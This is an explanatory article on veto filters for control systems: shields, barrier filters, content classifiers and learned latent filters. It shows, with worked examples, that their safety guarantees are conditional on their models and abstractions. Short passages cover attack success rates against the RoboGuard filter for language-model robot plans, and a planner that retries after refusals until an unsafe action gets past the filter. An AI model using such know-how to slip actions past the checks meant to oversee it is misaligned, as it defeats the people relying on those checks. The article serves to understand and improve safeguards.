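# How veto filters depend on their environment model and situation abstraction

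## What does a veto filter guarantee?

A veto filter checks every action that a planner proposes and lets it pass, blocks it or replaces it. The planner may be an autopilot, a learned driving policy, a language model or a human pilot. The filter sets no goals of its own. Control engineers mostly call it a safety filter or use the term run time assurance. When the filter refuses an action, the system takes a fallback action instead, such as braking in a car or declining to answer in a chatbot.

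The arrangement is popular because it splits the work between the planner and the filter. Planners change often, and the most capable ones tend to be the hardest to analyse. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, notes that verification methods for new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. If engineers can build and check the filter on its own, they can put an unverified planner into service much sooner. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "separation" for the promise that the safety argument attaches to the filter, so a developer can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the argument.

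A filter can err by refusing a safe action (a false positive) or allowing an unsafe one (a false negative). Eliminating only false negatives is easy, because a filter can keep a robot from hitting anything by never letting it move. Early self-driving prototypes were almost this cautious, and sometimes took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap to merge into. To distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones more precisely, a useful filter needs an environment model (an account of how the world responds to actions) and a situation abstraction (the reduced description of the current situation that it uses to decide). Any difference between the environment model and the real system is called model mismatch.

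### Five families of filter

A shield is computed from a finite model of the environment and a formal safety rule. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial, error and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts. The shield then either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects the learner's choice.

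Barrier filters work on continuous quantities such as distance and speed. The engineer defines a barrier function, which is non-negative inside the safe set (the states in which the system must stay), and the filter limits how fast the function's value may fall. The filter changes the planner's command as little as that limit allows.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an ethical governor, a veto filter for weapons. The governor compares each proposed lethal response with constraints based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a response is impermissible, the governor replaces it with the "null response", so the weapon does not fire, and notifies both the planner and the operator.

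A content classifier scores what a user sends to a language model, or what the model is about to send back, and the system refuses if the score is above some threshold. People judged what each text might lead to when they labelled the training examples, and the classifier learns those judgments instead of using an explicit environment model.

An airliner's flight envelope protection sits between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces and limits commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The planner is usually the pilot. The situation abstraction is a short list of readings, such as airspeed and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

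### The guarantee is a conditional

Barrier filters and related methods in robotics were developed in separate research communities, each with its own vocabulary. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, put them into one framework. They model the system as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), where the next state depends on the current state x, the action u and a disturbance d. The disturbance covers everything the model does not predict, such as wind, worn motors and modelling error, and the designer assumes that it always lies in some set D. Certain states, such as collisions, count as failures. The safe set is smaller than the set of non-failure states, because a drone that has not yet crashed is already unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

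In this framework every filter has a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. The monitor scores a proposed action, either by looking up a function that somebody computed in advance or by simulating forward. The intervention scheme switches to the fallback or adjusts the action when the score is negative. Two requirements tie the parts together:

- The monitor may pass an action only if the present state is not a failure and the fallback policy could keep the system safe from the next state onward, for every d in D.
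- Whenever the fallback itself passes the monitor, the action that the filter sends to the motors must pass too.

The proof then proceeds by induction. At the start the fallback passes the monitor's check, so the action the filter outputs passes too. By the monitor's definition, the fallback can still keep the system safe from the next state, so a safe option exists at the next step and the same argument applies. The filter may never use the fallback, but it keeps it available. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, regards this as a structural limitation of filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre, because they often check whether the backup is feasible rather than whether the planner's own course stays safe.

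A veto filter guarantees that the system stays in the safe set if four conditions hold: the system starts in the safe set, the environment model covers what the world really does, the situation abstraction separates safe situations from unsafe ones, and the fallback action works when the filter uses it. The guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, even if the planner is a neural network that nobody understands. But the conditions are all about the filter and the world, and the proof assumes them without establishing any of them.

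Even the condition on the starting state excludes some states in which the system has not yet failed. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give the example of a car whose steering angle departs from the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which leaving the road is unavoidable, and no filter can help a system that starts in such a state.

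Hsu and colleagues call the full set of conditions on a guarantee the operational design domain, a term from the car industry. They use it to answer the common complaint that formal methods promise absolute safety. A guarantee, they argue, only states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure. Newer theorems are also conditional. *GUARDIAN* (2026) proves that a filter whose perception is under attack keeps the system in the safe set if the true initial state is in that set and two further assumptions hold, one of which the filter can only check while running. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) shows that the original certificate remains valid however the filter's strictness varies over time, as long as the assumptions of the design domain hold. Wan and colleagues add the easily forgotten condition that the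 planner must have no way to control the motors except through the filter.

### A car on a wet road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its filter lets the planner drive as long as the car could still stop in time, and otherwise applies full brakes. Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a similar filter on a robot that explores unmapped space. That filter brakes whenever an action would leave the robot unable to stop inside the area its sensors have confirmed as free. The proof assumes that the robot's own dynamics are known.

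A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the engineers set the filter for braking at 8 m/s². The car then needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop, so the filter triggers braking when an obstacle is 25 m away. On a wet road the tyres allow only 5 m/s², and the car needs 400/10 = 40 m. If braking starts at 25 m, the square of the speed at the obstacle is 400 − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so the car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

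Nothing malfunctioned, and the filter intervened exactly when the proof requires. One second into the braking, the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 7.5 m left, but by the filter's formula it needs 14 m to stop. Every action now fails the monitor, including the full braking already under way. The requirement on the intervention scheme no longer applies, because it holds only while the fallback passes.

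### Where error enters

The failure on the wet road comes from a prediction error, one of four sources of failure, because the environment model's value for tyre grip is too high. People's behaviour is harder to predict than tyre grip. To stop robots from freezing in traffic, some designers make the filter allow for a narrower range of behaviour from nearby drivers and pedestrians. Hsu and colleagues note that the filter then usually loses its all-time guarantee unless designers make further assumptions about how those people behave.

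Errors can also enter earlier, through sensing and abstraction. If the road is dry and the brakes deliver the full 8 m/s², but the camera places the obstacle 5 m farther away than it is, the car starts braking 20 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 9 m/s. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), most safety filters assume perfect information about the state, which real systems rarely have. The tutorial by Wabersich and colleagues makes this assumption explicitly.

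Better calculation cannot always make up for what the sensors miss. Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ is at least 1 for any two situations that call for different decisions. Here α is the risk that the filter certifies an unsafe action, β is the probability that it blocks the useful action, and δ measures how much the data reaching the filter differ between the two situations, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a car forty metres from the obstacle can safely drive on if the tarmac is dry, but not if it is wet. If the car's sensors cannot tell the two apart at all, δ is 0, and a filter that keeps α down to 1% can let the planner drive on at most 1% of the time when the road is dry.

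The guarantee also depends on how harm is defined. A filter that counts only contact with the obstacle ahead will record a successful stop even if a lorry runs into the back of the car. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a household robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents without breaking any limit on force or position. A rule against this works only if a designer thinks to write it and the robot recognises the bottles. The survey warns that verifying a logical formula exactly does not show that its terms refer to the right things in the room.

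The last assumption is about execution. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second between the decision and the brakes. On the dry road, that delay makes it hit the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s, even if every other assumption is true. Many filters also solve an optimisation problem at each step, and Gao and colleagues point out that the problem can become infeasible near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter has to intervene. They say that in practice a filter needs, among other things, fresh state estimates, a solver that meets its deadlines and a fallback for when the solver fails. The fallback may also be wrong for the machine. Stopping is safe for most cars most of the time, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

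### A theorem about a model and a claim about a system

The proof was about a car that brakes at 8 m/s², and it still holds for that car despite the wet-road crash. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a doctoral thesis (Gurriet, 2020), distinguishes between a system and a model of it. The system is what perfect measurements of the physical machine would show. A model is a mathematical description of how the system's state changes, and it need not be exact. It can give a set of possible rates of change for each state and action. The model is valid if the real rate of change always falls inside that set, in which case a guarantee proved for everything in the set also holds for the machine.

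The theorem therefore supports the claim only if the model is valid, and only measurement can provide evidence of that. Measurements cover only some conditions, so an engineer can have some confidence in a model but never certainty. Gurriet makes similar assumptions about sensing and actuation, namely that the true state lies within a stated distance of the estimate and the true motor input lies within a stated distance of the command. He also makes an assumption about the timing of the control loop. Any of these assumptions can fail in operation.

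The usual remedy is to make the set larger, which makes it more likely to contain the true conditions but also makes the filter more cautious. Gurriet's example is an airliner, whose mass falls as it burns fuel, whose drag is fixed but imperfectly known, and whose wind conditions are variable and uncertain. The engineer partly sets the range of wind conditions by deciding in what weather the aircraft may fly. For the car, a filter that allows for any deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s² brakes at 40 m. On a dry road the car then stops 15 m short of the obstacle. This safety margin is a band of probably safe actions that the filter blocks anyway, so the larger set keeps the car safe in the rain but causes false positives on a dry road. The guarantee still covers only conditions within the set. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, and if the filter starts braking at 40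 m, the car hits the obstacle at over 15 m/s.

### Which filters have a theorem

Shields, barrier filters, filters based on reachability analysis (which computes every state the system could get into) and predictive filters (which check for a feasible backup trajectory) all have safety theorems, but the theorems make different assumptions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can break its safety rule only after the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. The theorem for a barrier filter assumes a valid barrier function and correct dynamics.

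When a designer replaces the hand-written model with a learned one, the theorem usually no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues state that filters which rely on a neural network to score safety have no guarantees, although statistical theory can provide a probabilistic one if training and deployment conditions come from the same distribution. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter built on a world model, an environment model learned from data, and corrects it during operation with estimates of its prediction error. The paper reports that the filter improves safety over existing methods in simulation and on hardware, but has no formal guarantee.

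Content classifiers have no such theorem. Their evidence is the rate of false positives and false negatives measured on a set of test cases. For the ethical governor, Arkin and colleagues present a design, a prototype and a demonstration, which is weaker evidence than either a proof about the world or a measured error rate. For flight envelope protection, engineers derive the limits from a model of the aircraft, but confidence in the whole system rests on simulation, flight tests and years of service.

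RoboGuard filters the plans that a language model gives a robot. A separate language model first translates general rules such as "do not harm anyone" into logical constraints on the scene at hand, and a formal procedure then makes the plan conform to them. Only the second step is exact, so the evidence that the whole filter works comes from measurement rather than proof. Gao and colleagues report that RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%, and that attacks adapted to the filter succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of cases.

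Such a figure describes only the tested cases. It can become worthless under distribution shift, when people use the filter in conditions that differ from those in which they built or tested it, even if the filter has no visible fault. Rare failures are a problem even without a shift. By Gao and colleagues' formula, 50 independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 5.8%.

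A filter's error rate per task can also be much higher than its error rate per action. Wan and colleagues consider a filter that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time and a planner that keeps proposing alternatives until one gets through. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Retrying would not raise this chance if the errors always occurred together. But planners commonly retry after a refusal, and a 5% per-action error rate does not bound the chance that an unsafe action eventually gets through.

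## When does a proof about a simplified situation hold in the real one?

The braking filter reduced the world to a few numbers, one of which was wrong. A shield simplifies the world much more. Its designer replaces the environment with a finite set of abstract states and a list of the possible steps between them, so that a computer can check every case. The resulting proof is exact for this model but does not by itself cover the real environment.

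### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The planner is a learning program that tries to save heating energy.

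The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events second by second and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. The designer then writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which is the shield's environment model. It describes how the water level can change under each valve setting and leaves out the heater, because heating doesn't affect whether the rule is broken.

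An algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the controller and the environment. In each turn the environment picks the next reading of the water level and the controller answers with an action. The controller loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state. To solve the game, the algorithm discards the error state, then repeatedly discards every state from which the environment can force the game into a discarded state, until there are no more to discard. From any state that remains, the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does within the abstraction. The shield is a table that lists, for each remaining state, the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

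The tank's game has 602 states, and solving it produces limits that nobody wrote into the rule. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. If such a shield blocks actions that are harmless in the real environment, the abstraction is too coarse, and a better algorithm would not help.

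Newer shields often work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that computes the risk of each action a in each abstract state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any later behaviour can achieve from s′. The user sets a threshold, for instance a 5% risk within 15 steps, and the shield lists the actions that stay within it. If no action does, the shield lists the least risky ones, even though they exceed the threshold. Users who want a worst-case guarantee can replace chance events with an opponent's choices, as in the tank game.

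The library automates the calculation, but the user still has to supply the model and write a translation function that converts each observation into an abstract state, for example by rounding a position to a grid cell. The calculation assumes both are correct, so it cannot reveal an error in either.

### One missing transition

Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer has already constructed an abstraction. They also require it to be conservative, meaning that any sequence of actions and observations the real environment can produce must also be possible in the abstraction. Solving the game makes every path in the abstraction safe, so every real path is safe if the abstraction includes them all. The proof does not cover real paths that the abstraction omits.

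For example, a robot on a three-by-three grid might start at the left end of the middle row and have to reach the right end, which takes two moves east through the centre cell. A pit lies directly south of the centre. In the designer's abstraction, each move takes the robot exactly one cell in the chosen direction, so the shield blocks only the three moves that point into the pit.

Suppose the floor of the centre cell slopes, so that a robot driving east from there slides south into the pit one time in ten. The abstraction is missing one transition, from the centre to the pit under "east". A planner that takes the short route will lose its robot on about one trip in ten, even though the shield does what its proof describes. If the designer adds the missing transition, the algorithm removes "east" from the list for the centre cell, and the planner must take the four-move detour through the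 top row. The algorithm would do the same if the robot slid only one time in a million, because the environment in the game may pick any transition in the abstraction.

The opposite mistake only makes the robot less efficient. If the abstraction includes the slide but the real floor is flat, the robot makes two unnecessary moves and stays safe. A shield with a risk threshold also requires the model's probabilities to be right. With a threshold of 5%, it blocks "east" if the model gives the slide its true probability of 10%, but allows the move if the designer wrote 4%.

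The construction also determines what the shield does after something contradicts the abstraction. Suppose the water level in the tank jumps by 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction rules out. The controller then wins the game, because it only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state the "paradise state", because the controller can no longer lose. The shield therefore allows every action from then on, even though the jump is a good reason to distrust the abstraction.

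In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) avoid the problem by defining their safety model to contain exactly the transitions that are possible in the real environment, however unlikely.

Their experiments test shields with up-to-date models in an environment that changed after training. A program learned a route through a small grid world, and the researchers then placed obstacles across that route. Without a shield, the program drove into them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop, it halted in front of the obstacles and never reached the goal. A shield that also simulated the consequences of its own corrections one step further ahead led it to the goal by a new route. Both shields prevented collisions because they could check moves against the new obstacles. The result supports keeping the shield separate from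 the planner, but provides little evidence about how a shield performs when its own model is out of date.

A shield that allows for every possible behaviour of moving objects quickly becomes restrictive. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move at most one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, which is more than half of either of their grids (36 and 49 cells). A shield that treats all of those cells as occupied is safe, but it may leave the robot nowhere to go.

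### Shields learned from experience

Since designers often cannot write a complete abstraction, some researchers let the shield learn one while the planner learns its task. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), the shield starts with no model. An algorithm records sequences of actions and outcomes, merges states that appear to behave alike, and regularly builds a new shield from the result. Merging lets the shield block an action the planner has never tried if it resembles one that ended badly.

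The shield has to classify actions whose effects nobody has seen. If it blocks them, the planner cannot find out what they do and may never learn its task. Waga and colleagues therefore treat unknown transitions as safe, whereas a conservative abstraction would treat them as unsafe. As a result, the planner can make a new kind of mistake at least once.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once its learned model is an abstraction of the real system, meaning that the model contains everything the real system can do and predicts the same outcomes. They argue that learning eventually produces a good enough model if the planner keeps trying all the available actions, each training episode is long enough to reach every state, and the system always responds in the same way to the same actions by the controller and the environment. Neither the proof nor the argument establishes how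 many violations happen before then, or when they stop.

In experiments on a 5 × 5 grid with a second robot moving at random, unshielded training produced an average of 6,996 episodes with a collision or similar failure. The learned shield reduced this by only a fifth, to 5,623, compared with a reduction of about 77% in a car-racing simulation. In the grid, the finished controllers completed 73% of test episodes safely with the shield and 80% without it. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had generalised too broadly and blocked moves that the planner needed to explore.

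In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues drop the requirement that the system respond the same way each time. They tested their method on 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles, on which a robot may slide in an unintended direction. After every 1,000 episodes, their program learned a new probabilistic model from all the data recorded so far and computed a new shield. That shield allowed an action if the chance of avoiding a pit over the next two steps was at least 95% of the best chance available.

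During training, the program assumed that an unknown action left the robot's safety unchanged. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend assuming instead that an unknown action breaks the rule. This is sensible because a finished system has less need to explore. But the stricter assumption protects only against actions that the program has never seen in a given abstract state, not against rare outcomes of familiar actions.

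Robots in a medium-sized grid with pits on alternating sides fell into pits consistently at first, as the method implies. The shielded robots began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the largest grid of this type, some shielded runs still had many violations at the end of 30,000 episodes. Tappler and colleagues suspect that the learned models missed information that mattered for safety. In another set of grids, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

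Even here, people chose part of the abstraction by hand. For each tile, the learning program received only the type of terrain and which of the four neighbouring tiles were pits, not the tile's coordinates. If two tiles with the same description differed in some other way that affected safety, the program could distinguish them only by the moves that led to them.

### Two situations with one latent

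A robot that works from camera images usually has no such hand-written description. Instead, a trained neural network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent. The rest of the world model predicts how the latent will change under each action, and the filter bases its decision on the latent. The latent is the situation abstraction, and nobody has specified what it must contain.

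*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a latent safety filter must be wrong in one of two situations if its encoder maps both to the same latent and the planner proposes the same action in both, but the action is safe in only one. The filter computes its verdict from the latent and the action alone, so it gives the same verdict in both situations. Passing the action is a false negative in the unsafe situation, and refusing it is a false positive in the safe one.

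The argument holds whether the filter applies a classifier, a barrier function or a value computed by reachability analysis to the latent, and however much data is used to train them. A filter that chose at random would only divide the errors between the two situations. This is the extreme case of Wan and colleagues' bound, where the two situations give the filter identical data.

Mootz and colleagues also separate two reasons an encoder may fail to distinguish two situations. If both situations produce the same sensor readings, no encoder can distinguish them, and the robot needs another sensor. If the readings differ but the encoder has discarded the difference, a second encoder that uses the same readings can recover it.

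Hand-written abstractions also merge situations, but the game covers every behaviour the abstraction allows in the merged state, and the filter blocks an action if any of those behaviours could force a violation. A trained classifier's score is usually closer to the average outcome in its training data. If most of the situations that share a latent were harmless, the classifier may score the dangerous one as harmless too.

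### Heating wax and pouring rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this problem on a robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax from rising above 72°C. The planner left the pan where it was, so only the filter could prevent overheating, by lifting the pan. The researchers trained one world model and filter on colour images, and another on colour and infrared images. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed in 85% of them.

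On average, the colour-only filter intervened when the wax was cooler than it was when the other filter intervened, though the temperature varied far more, so late intervention was not the only problem. Its fallback then left the pan on the hotplate. The robot had learned this fallback policy inside the world model, which predicted the effects of lifting poorly. When the researchers gave the model the actions from a recording in which the arm lifted the pan safely, it predicted a violation. Training a policy on such predictions does little to encourage lifting. The experiment therefore broke two of the guarantee's conditions, because the abstraction did not separate hot wax from cooler wax and the fallback did not work.

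When the researchers gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, a simple classifier using the colour encoder's output could tell whether the wax was too hot with 63% accuracy, compared with 98% for infrared. Ordinary accuracy was 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, which hides much of the problem. Most of the images showed safe wax, so a classifier could score well by usually answering "safe". The researchers also estimated that colour images remove about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, and infrared images about 80%.

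In the other task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling. Colour images removed about 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, but they do not show whether the bottle is full. The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, and recorded the world model's prediction just before each spill. For over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the image-only model put the chance of one below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger gave a prediction that low only once.

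Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, meaning that the robot's observations do not reveal whether it is breaking the rule now. They call the rice problem a prediction gap, meaning that the failure is visible once it occurs, but earlier observations do not allow a reliable forecast. In traditional control, an engineer who cannot measure a temperature still has a variable for it and can track how uncertain it is. A learned latent may contain no information about temperature, and then the engineer has no variable whose uncertainty they can track.

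To address the estimation gap, the researchers used infrared only in training. The world model received colour images but had to predict the infrared images too, which pushed it to learn how actions affect heat. With this model, the colour-only robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the extra training could not add temperature information to the colour images, and the encoder's output still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about safety. The filter intervened earlier than the one with an infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures, so the robot lost some heating time. For the wax, that loss is small compared with the benefit of a working fallback.

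To address the prediction gap, they kept the world model unchanged and lowered the predicted risk at which the filter refuses an action. They chose the new threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit an error rate, and aimed to let through about 12% of the pours that would cause a spill. The resulting threshold was 2% for the image-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. Both filters then let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the image-only filter in 18%.

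The image-only filter hardly distinguished dangerous pours from harmless ones, allowing 14% of the former and 18% of the latter. Under Wan and colleagues' bound, a filter with no relevant information cannot get the sum of its two error rates below 100%. The image-only filter's sum was 96%, because it allowed 14% of dangerous pours and refused 82% of harmless ones. With touch, the sum is 54%. Calibration made the image-only robot safer by making it refuse most pours, because the camera could not supply the information the filter needed to tell which were dangerous.

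These trials were small, and the researchers designed the tasks so that one known quantity was missing. They added an infrared camera because they already knew that temperature mattered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions are harder to identify in more complex environments.

### How much caution does a latent force?

A proof about latents can hold for the real system if the filter keeps a large enough margin. Mootz and colleagues describe two such margins from earlier work. One grows with the world model's error in predicting the latent, and the other allows for how much safety can vary among the real states behind a single latent. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot working from images does not have. Mootz and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that needs only a log of past actions, each labeled by whether it turned out to be safe.

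Exact matches don't work for this because two camera images almost never produce identical latents. Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells and consider a filter that gives one verdict per cell. They define the overlap as the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning an action that led to a failure. Suppose a log contains 100 safe actions in three cells. The first has 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third has 20 safe actions and five hazards. The overlap is 50%, because the second and third cells contain 50 of the 100 safe actions.

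The overlap is also the minimum share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse to avoid accepting any logged hazard. The second and third cells contain hazards, so the filter must refuse every action in them, including 50 safe ones. It can accept everything in the first cell, so it doesn't have to refuse any other safe actions. The same counting works for any log and any division into cells.

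Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs of filter in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and each episode placed a block somewhere in the maze. The block appeared in the camera images, but the ball's measured position and speed gave no sign of it. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The designs differed in how the safety labels entered the training:

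- a classifier trained with the labels on top of an unchanged world model;
- a world model that had to predict the labels as part of its own training, with the filter using its latent;
- a separate encoder trained on the labels alone, which the filter used while the planner kept the original world model.

The researchers calibrated each of the three filter designs to accept about 2% of hazards, then ran the same planner with each one.

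| Source of the filter's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder was better on every measure in the table. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder reduced those figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they kept the planner from making progress in more than 60% of episodes.

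The researchers then isolated the cause using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With the unchanged world model, the two latents in a pair were almost identical, and the filter gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair. The block was in the image, but the encoder had discarded it. An encoder can learn to predict its own next latent well without keeping every feature that matters for safety. The separate encoder's filter gave the correct verdict on both scenes in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised its filter's score only from 0 to 10%.

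All three filters in the test met the 2% error rate, but two of them accepted more than a tenth of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards involved walls, which a filter can avoid by using the ball's position and speed, so good results with walls hid the failures with the block. An average error rate across all hazards can therefore be the same for a filter that detects a particular danger and one that rarely detects it.

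The overlap can rank latents at the same resolution, but it does not give the minimum caution that any filter would need. The first filter refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%, because a trained classifier can give different verdicts within a cell and the calibration allowed it to miss some hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the unchanged world model and to 37% for the separate encoder. If each cell held only one action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder.

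Refusing every cell with a logged hazard does not block all new hazards either. When Mootz and colleagues applied that rule to fresh data, using the separate encoder, the filter still accepted a little over 1% of hazards and refused more than 40% of safe actions. The comparison comes from one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the two weaker designs. The calibration also used random actions, so its 2% limit does not automatically apply to actions a planner chooses.

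## How much model error can a barrier filter absorb?

A barrier filter works with continuous quantities such as distance, so its environment model can be slightly wrong, whereas a shield's model either includes the slide into the pit or omits it. For a barrier filter, an engineer can calculate how far an error of a given size can push the system out of the safe set. This calculation needs an upper bound on the error, which must be established separately from the proof.

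### The barrier condition

Suppose a wheeled robot has to stay at least 20 cm from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 20 cm, so that h is zero on the line the robot must not cross and negative beyond it. At every time step, the filter imposes the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, chosen by the designer. With γ = 0.2, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining distance in one step. From h = 10 cm it may go to 8 cm, then to 6.4 cm, and so on, getting ever closer to the line without crossing it. If h is non-negative now, the condition makes it non-negative at the next step, and so at every later one.

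The filter picks the action closest to the planner's proposal from those that meet the condition. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *When are safety filters safe?* that, in the continuous-time version, a high γ makes the filter less restrictive but more short-sighted. The robot can then approach quickly, but it has to brake late and hard.

The filter has to choose an action before it can observe the next state, so it applies the condition to the state that its model predicts. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, define the barrier loss as the amount by which the real h falls below the predicted h. An error that leaves the robot farther from the wall than predicted counts as zero. To allow for the loss, the designer adds a margin c:

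h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

If the loss never exceeds w, the real h is at least the predicted h minus w, and therefore

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state) + (c − w)

When c is at least w, the last term is not negative, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. When c is smaller, each step can lower h by a further w − c, but only a share 1 − γ of the accumulated shortfall carries over to the next step. The total shortfall is therefore at most (w − c) · (1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + …) = (w − c)/γ. If the robot starts in the safe set, h never falls below (c − w)/γ.

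Suppose the filter has no margin and a draught that the model leaves out pushes the robot 1 cm towards the wall at every step. If the planner keeps driving at the wall, h falls from 10 cm to 7, 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1 cm, and the robot crosses the line on the fifth step. It then approaches h = −5 cm, where the condition requires a retreat to −4 cm but the draught pushes the robot back to −5 cm. If the designer adds a margin of 1 cm but the real error is 3 cm, the limit is (1 − 3)/0.2 = −10 cm, which leaves the robot only 10 cm from the wall.

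These limits describe the worst case, in which the error always points towards the wall and the planner always moves towards the wall as fast as the filter allows. If the 1 cm push came from either side with equal chance at each step, the robot would typically be within about 2 cm of the line. Steady errors, such as wind or a badly aligned wheel, can push the robot further over the line than random ones of the same size. A higher γ reduces the accumulation. With γ = 0.5, the 1 cm draught can push the robot only 2 cm over the line, if its motors are strong enough for the sharper corrections.

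### A protected set that grows with the error

Control engineers call this kind of graceful failure input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions designed for it, and *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a general definition. For disturbances up to a stated bound, the system must stay in a set that enlarges the original safe set by an amount that depends on the bound. For the robot without a margin, the larger set extends 5 cm past the line if the error is at most 1 cm per step, and 15 cm if the error is at most 3 cm per step.

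Wabersich and colleagues derive the same result for systems that change continuously. In the simplest case, the filter keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant. If model error can lower that rate by at most e, the rate can't be negative when h is −e/α, so h can fall no lower. The largest possible violation is therefore e/α, which is proportional to e.

Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, whose barrier filter was supposed to keep its tilt and rate of tilt within limits. The model did not match the real Segway, and the Segway slightly exceeded the limits. After the researchers corrected the model with data from the Segway, the Segway stayed within them.

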